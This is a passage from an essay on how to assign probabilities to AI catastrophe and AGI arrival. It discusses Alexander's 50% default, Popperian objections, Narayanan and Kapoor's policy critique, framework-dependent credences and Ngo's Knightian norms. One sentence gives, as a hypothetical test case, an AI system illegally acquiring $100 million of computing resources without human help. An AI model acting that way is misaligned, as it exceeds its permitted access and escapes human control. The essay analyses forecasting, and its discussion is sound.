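Alexander then turned to the risk that AI destroys the world. He wrote that someone with zero knowledge should put the probability at 50%, and that people find this absurd because they already know a lot. They know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which calls for a low prior, and that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. His own estimate was 20%. So for catastrophe, he applied the 50% default only to a hypothetical person who knows nothing. As with the cancer drug, his knowledge gave him a reason to depart from 50%, though in 2021 he could think of no such reason for AGI.

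The podcasters Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani answered Alexander's five arguments in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), and objected strongly to the claim about 50%. Masrani had already criticized degrees of belief in *The Credence Assumption* (2021), though he said he had no objection to probability as a practical tool. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* (2020), he recommends making decisions the same way: we think up possible actions, criticize them, invent better ones, and take the one that best withstands criticism. This is useful when the options are poor, since assigning probabilities won't improve a badly designed plan. But one criticism of the $40 billion plan is that AGI may never come, and we can't tell how serious that criticism is without some idea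 of how likely AGI is.

Popper also argued that we can't predict what we will discover, because if we could describe a discovery fully we would already have made it. Some of his followers conclude that if AGI depends on a discovery, any probability for its arrival is meaningless. One of them cites the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who knew Fermat's Last Theorem as well as anyone. On the morning of 19 September 1994 he was close to giving up on his proof, with no idea that he was about to see how to repair it.

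The example shows that credences about discoveries can change suddenly, but it doesn't show that we should have none. Wiles was deciding whether to continue, which he did, rather than trying to state an accurate probability. We can also estimate how often discoveries happen without knowing what they will contain. By Davidson's figure, about one in 170 open mathematical conjectures is resolved in a given year. We can therefore tell that giving each one a 50% chance of being resolved next year would be badly wrong, even if we can't predict any of the proofs.

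### Narayanan and Kapoor on public policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a narrower objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on extinction risk estimates that nobody can justify to the public.

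A forecaster can justify an estimate with similar past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable theory. Astronomers use both to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer large ones should be. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither basis for estimating the risk of extinction by AI, so they think such estimates can only be guesses. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on a graph.

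A good track record doesn't settle which forecaster is right. One thought experiment compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with another who is otherwise equally good but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, reliably identifying the better forecaster by Brier score would take about a trillion questions. That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally, and roughly a hundred thousand questions should be enough, though that is still far more than anyone will ever ask about catastrophes.

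The difficulty is specific to very small probabilities. If one technology in ten arrives by its deadline, then after twenty questions a forecaster who always says 10% has about a 99% chance of outscoring one who always says 50%. Deadlines in 2100 still take too long to check, but forecasters can build a record on nearer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and consider forecasts of AI milestones achievable and useful. They complain mainly about definitions. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams, a definition they thought made the question nearly irrelevant to policy.

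They also claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader replied that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Both suggestions are close to what a defender of imprecise credence would say, and neither gives 50% any special role.

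### Probabilities that depend on the framework

A writer on LessWrong argued in February 2026 that more evidence may not resolve disagreement about the probability of unprecedented catastrophes. He calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure. The chance of a large asteroid strike is canonical even for a planet that no asteroid has ever hit, because everyone agrees about gravity and new observations bring their estimates together. For an AI catastrophe, he says, people disagree about the mechanism itself. If one theory predicts disaster and another predicts safety, but both predict everything we have seen so far, the Bayes factor between them is 1 and each side keeps its prior. The same event can even push the two sides in opposite directions, as when one sees the discovery of a security flaw as a sign of danger and the other sees it as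 a step toward fixing the flaw.

A critic replied that the ordinary world contains enough evidence about algorithms, politics and economics for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior. The writer answered that a large amount of data isn't enough unless it distinguishes between the theories. This is correct as a statement about Bayes' theorem, but whether the theories predict the same observations is a factual question, and he mostly assumes that they do. His remedy depends on finding cases where their predictions differ, or at least where both sides agree in advance what an observation would mean. One of his examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human help.

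He also objects that if a catastrophe is defined as a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no finite stretch of history can confirm that one has happened, because people might recover later.

Both problems are less severe for arrival dates. A forecast of arrival "by 2100" has a fixed deadline, when someone could check whether a definition such as the Forecasting Research Institute's had been met. People who expect AI progress to stall also predict different results over the next few years from those who expect it to continue, so the evidence will favour one side. This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the two sides still don't agree on a model of how often technologies get this far and then stop short.

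### Ngo on adding an allowance for ignorance

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposes in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) that some disputes about AI risk come from different conventions for stating beliefs. Some people report what their model of the world implies. Others first allow for everything their model may be missing, and they hear a confident number as a claim to superhuman foresight. Ngo noticed this in his own debates with Yudkowsky. He therefore advises people to describe their model ("I see very few ways we survive") before they give a number, so that the discussion is about AI rather than how much anyone can know.

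Ngo thinks the allowance should include the chance that the question itself is wrong. Someone in 1823 who asked whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 couldn't have imagined computer science. He suggests answers of the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". For AGI by 2100, a forecaster might say 40% yes, 35% no and 25% that "human level" will turn out to be a useless category. Ngo admits that people usually round these answers by adding the Knightian part to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. The forecaster's probability of AGI would then be 40% if Souf did the rounding, or 65% if Alexander put the burden on those who say AGI won't happen.

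Several readers accepted that models can be wrong but denied that this makes a catastrophe less likely. One pointed out that a person who stops trusting her model falls back on her prior, so her doubts are reassuring only if her prior is. The same holds for arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2100, and she is 60% confident that the model is sound. If her prior is 50%, her overall credence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If her prior is 5%, it is 56%. The more Knightian uncertainty she concedes, the more her answer depends on the prior she was trying to choose.
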